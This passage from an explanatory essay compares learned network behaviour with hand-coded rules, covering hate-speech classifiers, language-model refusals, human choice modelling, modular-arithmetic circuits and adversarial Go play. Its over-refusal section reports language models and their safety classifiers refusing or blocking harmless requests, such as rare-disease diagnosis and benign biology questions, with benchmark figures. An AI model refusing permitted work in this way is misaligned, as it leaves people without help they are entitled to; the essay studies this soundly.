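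The two BERT models missed 29% and 39% of the implied contempt, compared with 11% and 9% of the openly stated hatred. They had both of the word list's faults, though they missed less harm than SiftNinja did.

### Lists in the training data

These matches are weak evidence of rediscovery, because word lists helped to create much of the training data. Hateful posts are rare in random samples, so researchers often search for posts that contain listed words and have people label the results. The first set of tweets used in HateCheck came from such a search, based on Hatebase, a public collection of hateful terms.

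Collecting data this way can produce both faults. Hatred in polite language never enters the data, so the classifier has no examples of it. If the harmless examples come from ordinary posts, the listed words separate the two classes almost perfectly, and a classifier can score well by learning the list. If the harmless examples come from the same search instead, every post contains a listed word, so the classifier has to learn which words or contexts go with hateful labels.

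*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists this kind of selection as a possible source of bias in toxicity models, along with the opinions of the labellers and the mix of people who write online. HateCheck gives some evidence that the data matter. The two BERT models had the same design, but one classified 21% of neutral statements about groups correctly and the other 59%. A direct test would be to train the same classifier on posts collected without a word list and see whether the faults remain.

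### Harmless requests that language models refuse

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the models sometimes refuse harmless ones too. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as declining to give a helpful answer when a safe one is possible. An example would be refusing to tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 clearly harmless prompts that use alarming words. Some ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, or where to buy a can of coke. Others concern video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The team also wrote 200 harmful prompts for comparison, mostly by changing a few words in the harmless ones, and graded all the answers by hand.

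| Model | Harmless prompts refused outright | Harmless prompts partly refused | Harmful prompts refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original safety instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no instructions | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no instructions | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute most of the wrongful refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to a word such as "killing" and ignores its context. They suspect that such words appeared mainly in harmful requests during safety training, but they could not check because Meta had not published Llama 2's training data. Limited capacity is a poor explanation, since the Llama 2 model was ten times the size of the Mistral model.

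Some refusals don't fit a rule about single words. Llama 2 often correctly identified a question as being about a video game but still refused to answer. More than three quarters of GPT-4's outright refusals were responses to requests for fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. GPT-4 refused these because of the kind of information requested, regardless of whose it was.

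### How far over-refusal has fallen

Over-refusal has almost disappeared on XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in August 2026. But the prompts have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them or similar ones. On FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts, refusal rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%.

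OR-Bench includes a harder set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look dangerous. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, refused 88.6% of them. Model size alone does not explain such rates. On about 250 of these prompts that most of the study's eight open models refused, a 27-billion-weight Qwen model refused 90% and a 3-billion-weight Llama model refused 13%.

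Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused only 6.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts in Jordan's test, but a separate classifier blocked 17.4%. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, classifiers also screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and flagged prompts never reached the model. Such classifiers make it harder to say how far over-refusal has fallen, because a model can refuse less often while its users still receive many refusals.

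Some of the highest refusal rates come from biology and medicine. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign biology prompts, though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. Three models from other companies refused fewer than 1% of all prompts in the same test, including the borderline and harmful ones. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused nearly every question about diagnosing rare diseases, while three other models refused none. The questions Fable 5 refused were blocked before it wrote an answer.

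Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Fable 5.1's classifiers would still block some harmless uses as a precaution, but fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. On *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, the share of items refused fell from 80% with Fable 5 to 41% with Fable 5.1, and from 64% with Opus 5 to 41% with Opus 5.5.

Refusal rates also vary greatly between tests. Opus 5, which refused most GlobeBench items, refused none of the 1,490 laboratory requests in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of them. A low rate on one test is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another. None of these results shows whether the classifiers react to particular words or to whole topics.

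Better detection of harm can still bring more false alarms. In tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

### Which words still lead to refusals?

Zhang and colleagues measured how much individual words contribute to refusals in their eight open models. To the end of each of 96 prompts, they added either a harmful word, such as "bomb", or a neutral one of similar length, such as "garden". They then used the average difference in activations just before the model's answer to find a direction associated with refusal.

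The researchers then added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless OR-Bench prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and measured how far each word moved the activations along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes moved them furthest. The researchers had compiled a list of 99 harmful words from standard categories of dangerous requests, much as an engineer would compile a banned list. All 99 ranked in the top 16% of the vocabulary, and 52 ranked in the top 1%. The comparison is slightly circular, because 24 of the 99 words had helped to define the direction.

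The ranking depended on the surrounding request, whereas a banned-word list gives a word the same weight everywhere. When the researchers repeated the scan with ordinary prompts that the model almost never refused, words for weapons, drugs and hacking had much less effect. "Hack" fell from the 99th percentile to the 49th and "shoot" from the 91st to the 25th. Slurs and sexual terms stayed at the top.

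To check that the words affect behaviour, the team added the ten highest-ranked words from the second scan to 20 other ordinary prompts. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. This figure overstates the effect of the words alone, because the model nearly always treated the added word as part of the request. Adding "pornographic" to a request for a story, for example, may change what the user is asking for.

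To test how much wrongful refusals depend on this signal, the researchers subtracted the direction from Qwen3.5-4B's activations. At the strongest setting, the model's refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 88.6% to about 67%. The signal from harmful words therefore contributes to over-refusal, but reducing it left most of the refusals in place.

In Qwen3.5-4B, harmful words received no more attention than neutral ones, and most of the movement along the direction arose in later layers, so the network does not simply look words up either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features but also have their own. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) summarises evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. If so, a model could refuse a request it represents internally as harmless, much as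 Leela's last layers override a correct move.

Models also learn to refuse when they see phrases that no engineer would ban. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. If a model learns to refuse this request, it also learns to associate "create a video" and "Can you help me" with refusal.

The team tested this by having GPT-4o remove the harm from training requests while keeping as much of the wording as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without the usual safeguards refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, it refused 71%, and this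 fell to 45% when the harmless requests were reworded to be less like the originals.

Few of the ordinary examples resembled the harmful ones, so the model did not learn from them the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. Xue and colleagues therefore replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 harmless versions of the harmful requests. The model's refusal rate on school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, and on the hard OR-Bench prompts from nearly 100% to 59%. It also responded to more harmful requests, with the rate on one test rising from 1.4% to 8%. Dixon's team had used much the same remedy for toxicity classifiers, adding harmless examples that contained the words the classifiers had learned to associate with harm.

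The exact rates are uncertain, because Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". In the XSTest study, a similar search wrongly counted an answer that began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. That search gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on harmless prompts, compared with 8.4% in a hand count that included partial refusals.

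## Predicting human choices: utility functions and their biases

Economists and psychologists wrote formulas for what people prefer long before anyone trained a network on human labels. Many of these formulas concern gambles, because their payoffs and odds are known numbers. The simplest is expected value, which multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. By this measure, a coin flip that wins or loses $100 is worth $0.

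Expected utility theory, which dates from the eighteenth century, replaces each payoff with its utility, a measure of how much the payoff matters to the person:

value of a gamble = sum over outcomes of probability × u(payoff)

The curve u usually flattens as amounts grow, because an extra 100 dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

People break the rules of this theory in regular ways. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which counts payoffs as gains or losses from where the person stands now. Losses weigh more than equal gains, which is known as loss aversion, and small probabilities weigh more than they should. A common version of the value function, with numbers that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, is

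v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for a loss

For the coin flip, 100^0.88 is 57.5. Leaving out the adjustment to probabilities, the possible win adds 0.5 × 57.5 = 28.8 and the possible loss subtracts 0.5 × 2.25 × 57.5 = 64.7. The total is about −36, so the person refuses the bet. They would accept only if the prize exceeded about 251 dollars.

Prospect theory describes how people choose, whereas many economists also treat expected utility as a standard for choosing well. A network trained to predict choices should reproduce loss aversion wherever people show it. Whether loss aversion is a mistake is a separate question that matters when someone uses the network to decide what people want.

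### Curves learned from 9,831 pairs of gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles. The largest earlier collection covered fewer than 300 pairs. The researchers paid participants according to one randomly selected choice, then trained a series of neural networks, each with fewer restrictions than the last.

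In one of the most restricted models, a network converted each payoff into a utility, and two fixed formulas turned the utilities into a prediction. The expected utility formula above gave each gamble a value. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicted the choice from the difference between the two values, multiplied by a constant that measures how consistently people choose the gamble with the higher value. The network could learn any smooth curve for u. The curve it learned flattened for larger amounts and treated gains and losses differently, as theorists had proposed, and it predicted unseen choices better than any of the theorists' own curves. A second network also learned a curve for probabilities. This curve exaggerated low and medium probabilities, though much less than the curves used in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to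 their wider range of gambles.

These two networks recovered the hand-made theories, but their formulas already contained one function for utility and one for probability. Training therefore had to return two curves, much as fitting a chess formula with five piece values has to return five numbers. The networks rediscovered only the shapes of the curves.

| What training could adjust | Problems where the model predicted the majority's choice |
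|---|---|
| A utility curve | 81.4% |
| A utility curve and a probability curve | 82.3% |
| Any function of both gambles together | 84.8% |
| A mixture of two utility curves and two probability curves | 84.2% |

The unrestricted network predicted choices best, which shows that the classical theories were missing something. To find out what, the team let the utility curve depend on other payoffs. Including those in the same gamble barely improved the predictions, but including those in both gambles improved them a lot. People seem to value a gamble differently depending on the alternative, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows.

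The team then built the mixture, in which two small networks take both gambles as input and set the weight of each curve. One of the learned utility curves was symmetrical and the other showed loss aversion. One probability curve was a straight line, and the other exaggerated small chances. If the symmetrical curve were the one above without the factor of 2.25, the coin flip would be worth 0 on that curve, −36 on the loss-averse curve and −18 in an even mixture. The mixture therefore refines prospect theory by making loss aversion depend on the choice. For a gamble that is worse than the alternative in every outcome, the mixture skips the curves and uses a fixed probability of choosing it.

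The hand-made theories tended to beat the networks when data was limited to the amount earlier studies had. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version, also did better than original prospect theory on small samples and slightly worse on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that scarce data may have kept psychological theories simple. If so, the classical curves were good approximations given the data available, and more data justified a network's departures from them.

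### A moral model repaired with a network's predictions

A network can also help people improve a theory without replacing it. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people how a driverless car should act when it cannot avoid killing someone. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used about 15 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their hand-made model scored each group:

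score = sum of the members' values − penalty if saving them requires a swerve − penalty if they are crossing illegally

The model turned the difference between the two scores into a probability, as with gambles. It predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly, and a neural network with the same information predicted 76.8%. The highest possible accuracy was about 80.4%, because people facing the same dilemma disagree.

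The usual way to improve such a model is to look at the cases where it differs most from the data. In a data set this large, many of those cases are flukes. In the largest mismatch, 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of people made that choice, and the network predicted 17% for the odd case. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for cases where their model differed from the network's predictions rather than from the data, a method they call scientific regret minimization.

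One of these cases had a human crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. About 30% of people chose to hit the human. The network predicted 27%. The hand-made model predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value it assigned to a human and an animal. The researchers added a rule that always favours humans over animals. After four rounds of corrections of this kind, the hand-made model matched the network's 76.8%, and people could still read every term in it.

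People used the network to refine the theory here, but they had to recognise and name the missing rules themselves. Some of the first rules, such as favouring the young over the old, were contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, so finding them again mainly shows that the method works. Adding these contrasts to the network's inputs made almost no difference once it had enough data, which suggests that it had already learned them.

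Later rounds revealed effects that nobody had built in, and the team tested three of them in new experiments. When the alternative was a dog, people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. They also excused children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult was crossing with them. One of the four comparisons that tested this effect did not reach significance.

### Learning from rewards with a handful of units

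Prospect theory applies when people know the odds. When they have to learn the odds by trial and error, the standard hand-made rule keeps a value for each option and updates it after every reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

With α = 0.5, an option valued at 0.5 rises to 0.75 after a reward of 1 and falls to 0.25 after no reward.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted very small networks to the choices of individual animals and people in six tasks of this kind. Networks with one to four units best predicted the animals' choices. Predicting people's choices required 5 to 20 units, but even networks with two to four units predicted them better than every hand-made model that tracked the same number of quantities.

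As a control, the team also fitted the networks to simulated agents that followed the classical rules. The best networks predicted as well as the true rule and needed as many units as the rule had quantities. This shows that the networks could recover the classical rules when those rules were correct. When fitted to real animals and people, they instead learned refinements, such as a varying learning rate α and a situation-dependent tendency to repeat choices.

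These networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices from each subject to outperform the hand-made models, but people in such experiments usually make fewer than 200. The team therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained the small ones to reproduce its predictions for one person at a time.

### Centaur: one model for 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, dropped the hand-made structure altogether. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, on written records of more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, gave the choices of new participants a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for hand-made models and 56% for the original Llama. It beat the hand-made models, which included a version of prospect theory, in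 all but one experiment.

Centaur replaced those theories as a predictor but does not supply a new theory that people can read, though Binz and colleagues showed that it can help researchers find one. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each with ratings from four experts. A language model generated a possible explanation, that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule, and the cases where their predictions differed showed that people sometimes followed the reliable expert even without a tie. A weighted average of the two strategies then fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

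Critics doubt that Centaur's predictions depend on the tasks. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat hand-made models without any description of the task, by using patterns in a person's earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the hand-made models on all four tasks they tried. Their test is somewhat unfair, because the rest of the record showed a participant not obeying that order.

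Oh and Gobet (2026) tested the shortcut explanation more broadly in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on the same data and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When vague phrases such as "a shape" also replaced what participants had seen and the feedback they got, the models did worse than chance. Earlier choices are therefore enough to predict participants' behaviour in some experiments but not in most.

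Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion weights could match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. But on 18 new experiments, only three of their 14 models beat the best general language model without this training. They also cite a 2026 result that the later stages of training that turn a language model into an assistant make it match human behaviour less well.

In an offline test, a model predicts each choice from a person's real history. A rule that always repeats the last choice can do well on this test, but in an online test, where it runs on its own choices, it never switches. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur online in a task where the better of two options changes halfway through. Centaur had predicted choices in this task better than the original Llama, but it adapted more weakly to the change,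 and in some runs it never switched. Some turbulence models also do well offline but fail online.

Binz and colleagues had run a similar online test on another task, in which people balance exploring against earning. They reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. On the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, unlike people, did not adjust to the number of choices remaining. The two teams measured different things, so both results may be right.

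A model can also match people's choices by using a method that people don't use. According to a news report quoted in *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave general language models a description of one well-known task without training them on it. These models fit people's choices about as well as Centaur did, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

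### Opposite preferences behind the same choice

A model could predict people's choices perfectly without representing what they value. The utility curves in Peterson's networks reflect everything that regularly affects a choice, including mistakes, even though they look like values. Similarly, the Moral Machine network would be equally accurate whether people would defend their readiness to sacrifice criminals as a principle or regret it as a prejudice.

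The person who refuses the coin flip may really be hurt more than twice as much by losing as they are pleased by winning. Or they may care only about money and overreact to the thought of losing. An assistant that chooses on their behalf has to know which is true. If it is offered a coin flip that wins 110 dollars or loses 100, it should refuse in the first case. In the second, it should accept, because the bet gains 5 dollars on average.

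Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour can settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any R at all, some planner ignores R and produces exactly that behaviour, so the behaviour alone rules out no set of wants. The refusal of the coin flip then has at least five explanations:

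| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid losses more than to make gains | Rationally |
| Money | With an exaggerated fear of losing |
| To do whatever they in fact do | Rationally |
| To avoid whatever they in fact do | By always picking the worst option |
| Nothing | In a fixed way, whatever is at stake |

The last three are absurd, but they fit every choice the person will ever make. A natural response is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner. Their argument runs as follows:

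1. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone.
2. The three absurd explanations add only a little to that program, so they are among the simplest available.
3. A realistic explanation needs more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.
4. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes almost no extra code, so simplicity can't even distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

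The third step is a conjecture, while the others follow from the definitions in any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and that the same person may judge differently at another time. A realistic explanation of someone's behaviour therefore includes judgements that the behaviour does not determine.

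Their poker example shows how opposite desires can lead to the same action. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win his money and believe he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them.

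One reply is to watch Alice in other situations, such as a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but only because observers already assume a lot about how people think. Another is to look at how she decides. A calculation based on the cards would suggest that she wants money, and one based on Bob's manner would suggest that she wants Bob. But the observer would need to know what the quantities inside her head stand for, which is itself a hard problem.

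Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that absurd explanations still count as simple if the measure also includes running time. Requiring the wants and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but similar explanations could still meet this requirement by spreading their complexity over both parts.

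People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation. Machines would need some too. The most common one is that people usually choose what they value more and that their errors are random. The Bradley–Terry formula, used in both Peterson's networks and reward models, makes this assumption. If the errors are systematic, the model treats them as preferences, so it overestimates how much someone who overreacts to losses dislikes them.

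Armstrong and Mindermann think that assumption is too strong, because many human errors are systematic. They see promise in an attempt that starts from the assumption and then adjusts the planner to fit these errors. Their result does not rule out success with weaker assumptions, and they hope that a few modest ones, with enough data, would be sufficient.

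## When networks match engineers and when they do not

The eight resemblances between networks and hand-coded rules differ in how good the evidence is, what probably caused the match, and whether the network makes the same mistakes as the rule.

| What the network learned | What it approximates | Evidence | Likeliest explanation | Shared flaw | What removed the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: piece values, safe play | The result under perfect play | Outputs and probes; a causal test of caution in one network | Best rule within limits | Similar caution, but nobody compared the same positions | More search recovers most lost solutions |
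| Compilers: loop and call cues, a cost threshold for inlining | How a program will run | Weak for trained models; readable code from a language model | Same inputs and score; recall for the language model | Not established | – |
| Turbulence: the gradient model | Stress from unresolved eddies | Strong for an equation search, weaker for networks | Same inputs and score | Yes, unstable simulations | Scoring energy transfer too, on fine enough grids |
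| Optimizers: momentum | The best change to each weight | Strong: one component reproduced the output | Best rule within limits | Possible bias towards short runs, untested | – |
| Search: matching words weighted by rarity | Relevance | Strong for the parts, weaker for BM25 itself | Unsettled | Yes, keyword stuffing | No reliable remedy |
| Writing: length, lists, jargon | Quality | Controlled rewrites and retraining | Rule already in the labels, at least for length and lists | Yes, rewarding padding and jargon | Balanced labels and counterexamples, in part |
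| Harm: alarming words | Whether text is harmful | Behaviour and one causal test | Rule already in the training data | Yes, false alarms | Harmless examples with the same words, in part |
| Choices: utility curves | What people will choose | Weak, because the formula had a slot for each curve | Same inputs and score | Unclear, since loss aversion may not be an error | – |

There is good evidence of the shared flaw in turbulence, search, writing and harm. Researchers reduced it in three of these cases by changing the score or the training examples. In search, nobody has explained why some newer language models resist keyword stuffing.

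The table has no rows for networks that learned something engineers had not written. Researchers have studied several of these closely.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is too large. Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on the same task with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle, and the team described two methods these networks used to add them.

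The Clock algorithm adds angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network can calculate this by multiplying coordinates, since

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

and a similar formula gives the sine.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

1. It places 10 at (0.50, −0.87) and 3 at (0, 1).
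2. It takes the midpoint, (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15°.
3. It doubles the angle to 30°, which is again 1 o'clock.

The midpoint's angle is either half the sum of the two angles or directly opposite that, and doubling it gives the same answer in both cases. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, without multiplying its inputs together.

Unlike Clock, Pizza has trouble with numbers that sit opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, so Pizza can't tell their sums apart. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, three circles 91.4% and six circles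 100%.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how freely it could adjust its attention. Networks with learned attention, which gives them a way to multiply, mostly learned Clock, while those with fixed, equal attention learned Pizza. In one network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in outputs and the Clock formula for 75%. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the team established the doubling step only by running every input through the layer and did not show how the layer does it.

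Two later papers dispute that the algorithms are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one method, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The networks use looser conditions than exact remainders. Each group of neurons responds to a set of candidate answers, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap.

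*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then re-examined a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. Both contained the flat disc of midpoints that Pizza produces. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable. Another design, which received the two numbers side by side, learned a doughnut shape instead. The team counts the two shapes as one family because the disc is a flattened doughnut.

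Part of this dispute is about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Any two correct methods of addition are the same if described abstractly enough, but predicting flaws requires enough detail to distinguish methods that fail on different inputs. When Zhong's team left each network a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain distances between the two numbers. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance, and a unified account has to explain why the two networks differed.

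The circle may follow from the task. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that if a network fully learns that the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter, its representations must form a closed loop. Even so, a programmer would not write either algorithm.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four language models from 2021 to 2024, when answering short sums directly, used a different method from the one taught in school, which is to add column by column and carry the extra digit. Their training text almost certainly included many descriptions of the school method.

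The team used patching to find the parts of each model that mattered. In the smaller Llama 3 model, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to produce correct answers. Many of them responded to simple patterns. One neuron that contributed to solving 226 − 68 was active whenever the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. Each neuron made some answers slightly more likely, and together they made 158 the most likely.

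The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into these types. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on sums that fitted its pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, while accuracy on other sums fell less. This test matters because a large enough collection of partial rules can reproduce any calculation, so calling a network a collection of rules explains little unless removing a rule has the expected effect.

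On average, more of the neurons applied to the sums a model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the correct answer less total support. The mistakes therefore did not come from a shortage of rules. In Pythia, a model with public records of its training, the partial rules built up gradually, and the team found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier, more general method.

One likely reason the models did not use the school method is the form of their input. Llama 3 receives each number up to 1,000 as a single unit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model given one digit at a time might work differently. If shared inputs explain many matches, a network with different inputs should often learn a different rule, as happened here. The result also limits what recall can explain, since a rule can appear many times in a model's training data without the model using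 it.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero's piece values are close to the human ones, but it also learned ideas that strong players lacked. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such ideas without a list of known concepts:

1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for directions in the activations that separated the two.
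2. They kept a direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which usually chose other moves in the relevant positions, could learn from examples of it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because human games represented those directions about as well as AlphaZero's games did, or better.

They then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying its solutions, they found it in 24 of 51 new puzzles based on the same ideas. The gains ranged from 6 to 42 percentage points. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts and fell on two.

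This is modest evidence. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The retreat prepared to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which loses three points by the schoolbook values and works only because the king is weakened. A network can therefore produce games that fit the familiar piece values and still choose moves that those values would rule out.

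It is hard to say how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is new in this sense. In one late layer, positions from its own games varied along 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. But the number of directions is only a rough measure of the number of ideas.

### A blind spot in Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. The opponent loses to human amateurs, yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any person.

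The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million search steps per move.

No engineer designed this error, and people easily learn to avoid it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as other programs that have it. Networks from separate teams therefore share a mistake that comes from no known hand-written rule.

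Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Add examples of the ring to KataGo's training | A retrained attacker won 56% of games, even against very deep search |
| Alternate attack and defence for nine rounds | The final version beat the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games against moderate search |
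| Replace the convolutional network with a transformer | The new program still fell for the ring |

The last result rules out the type of network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never need to learn to judge such rings, because its opponent misjudges them the same way.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

Many functions fit any set of training data, and according to a popular theory, gradient descent tends to find a simple one. If so, networks should match engineers wherever the engineers' rule is short and accurate, and they should learn that rule before its exceptions. Momentum fits this prediction because the learned optimizer first behaved like momentum and later outperformed it. The gradient model is weaker evidence because the researchers had set their equation search to favor short formulas.

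Simplicity depends on which operations are easy. Adding two numbers and subtracting 59 is simple in a programming language, but averaging points on a circle is apparently simpler for some networks. The same may be true in search. An exact match is the easiest thing to program, but a network that represents related words by similar numbers needs extra work to tell "Quebec" from "Toronto", which may be why the ranking network counted both.

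Hundreds of partial rules for arithmetic don't look simple by any ordinary measure. Unless someone defines simplicity for a particular kind of network before training it, the theory can fit almost any outcome and so predicts very little.

### Do models converge on shared representations?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge, even between models of images and models of text. Researchers can test this by giving 1,000 pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model. For each item, they list the ten most similar items in each model and count how many are on both lists. If the models were unrelated, the lists would overlap by about 1% by chance.

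Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that other common measures of similarity are misleading. Representations with more dimensions look more alike by chance when the number of items is limited. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so larger models are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

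To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions many times, repeated the whole comparison each time, and set a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

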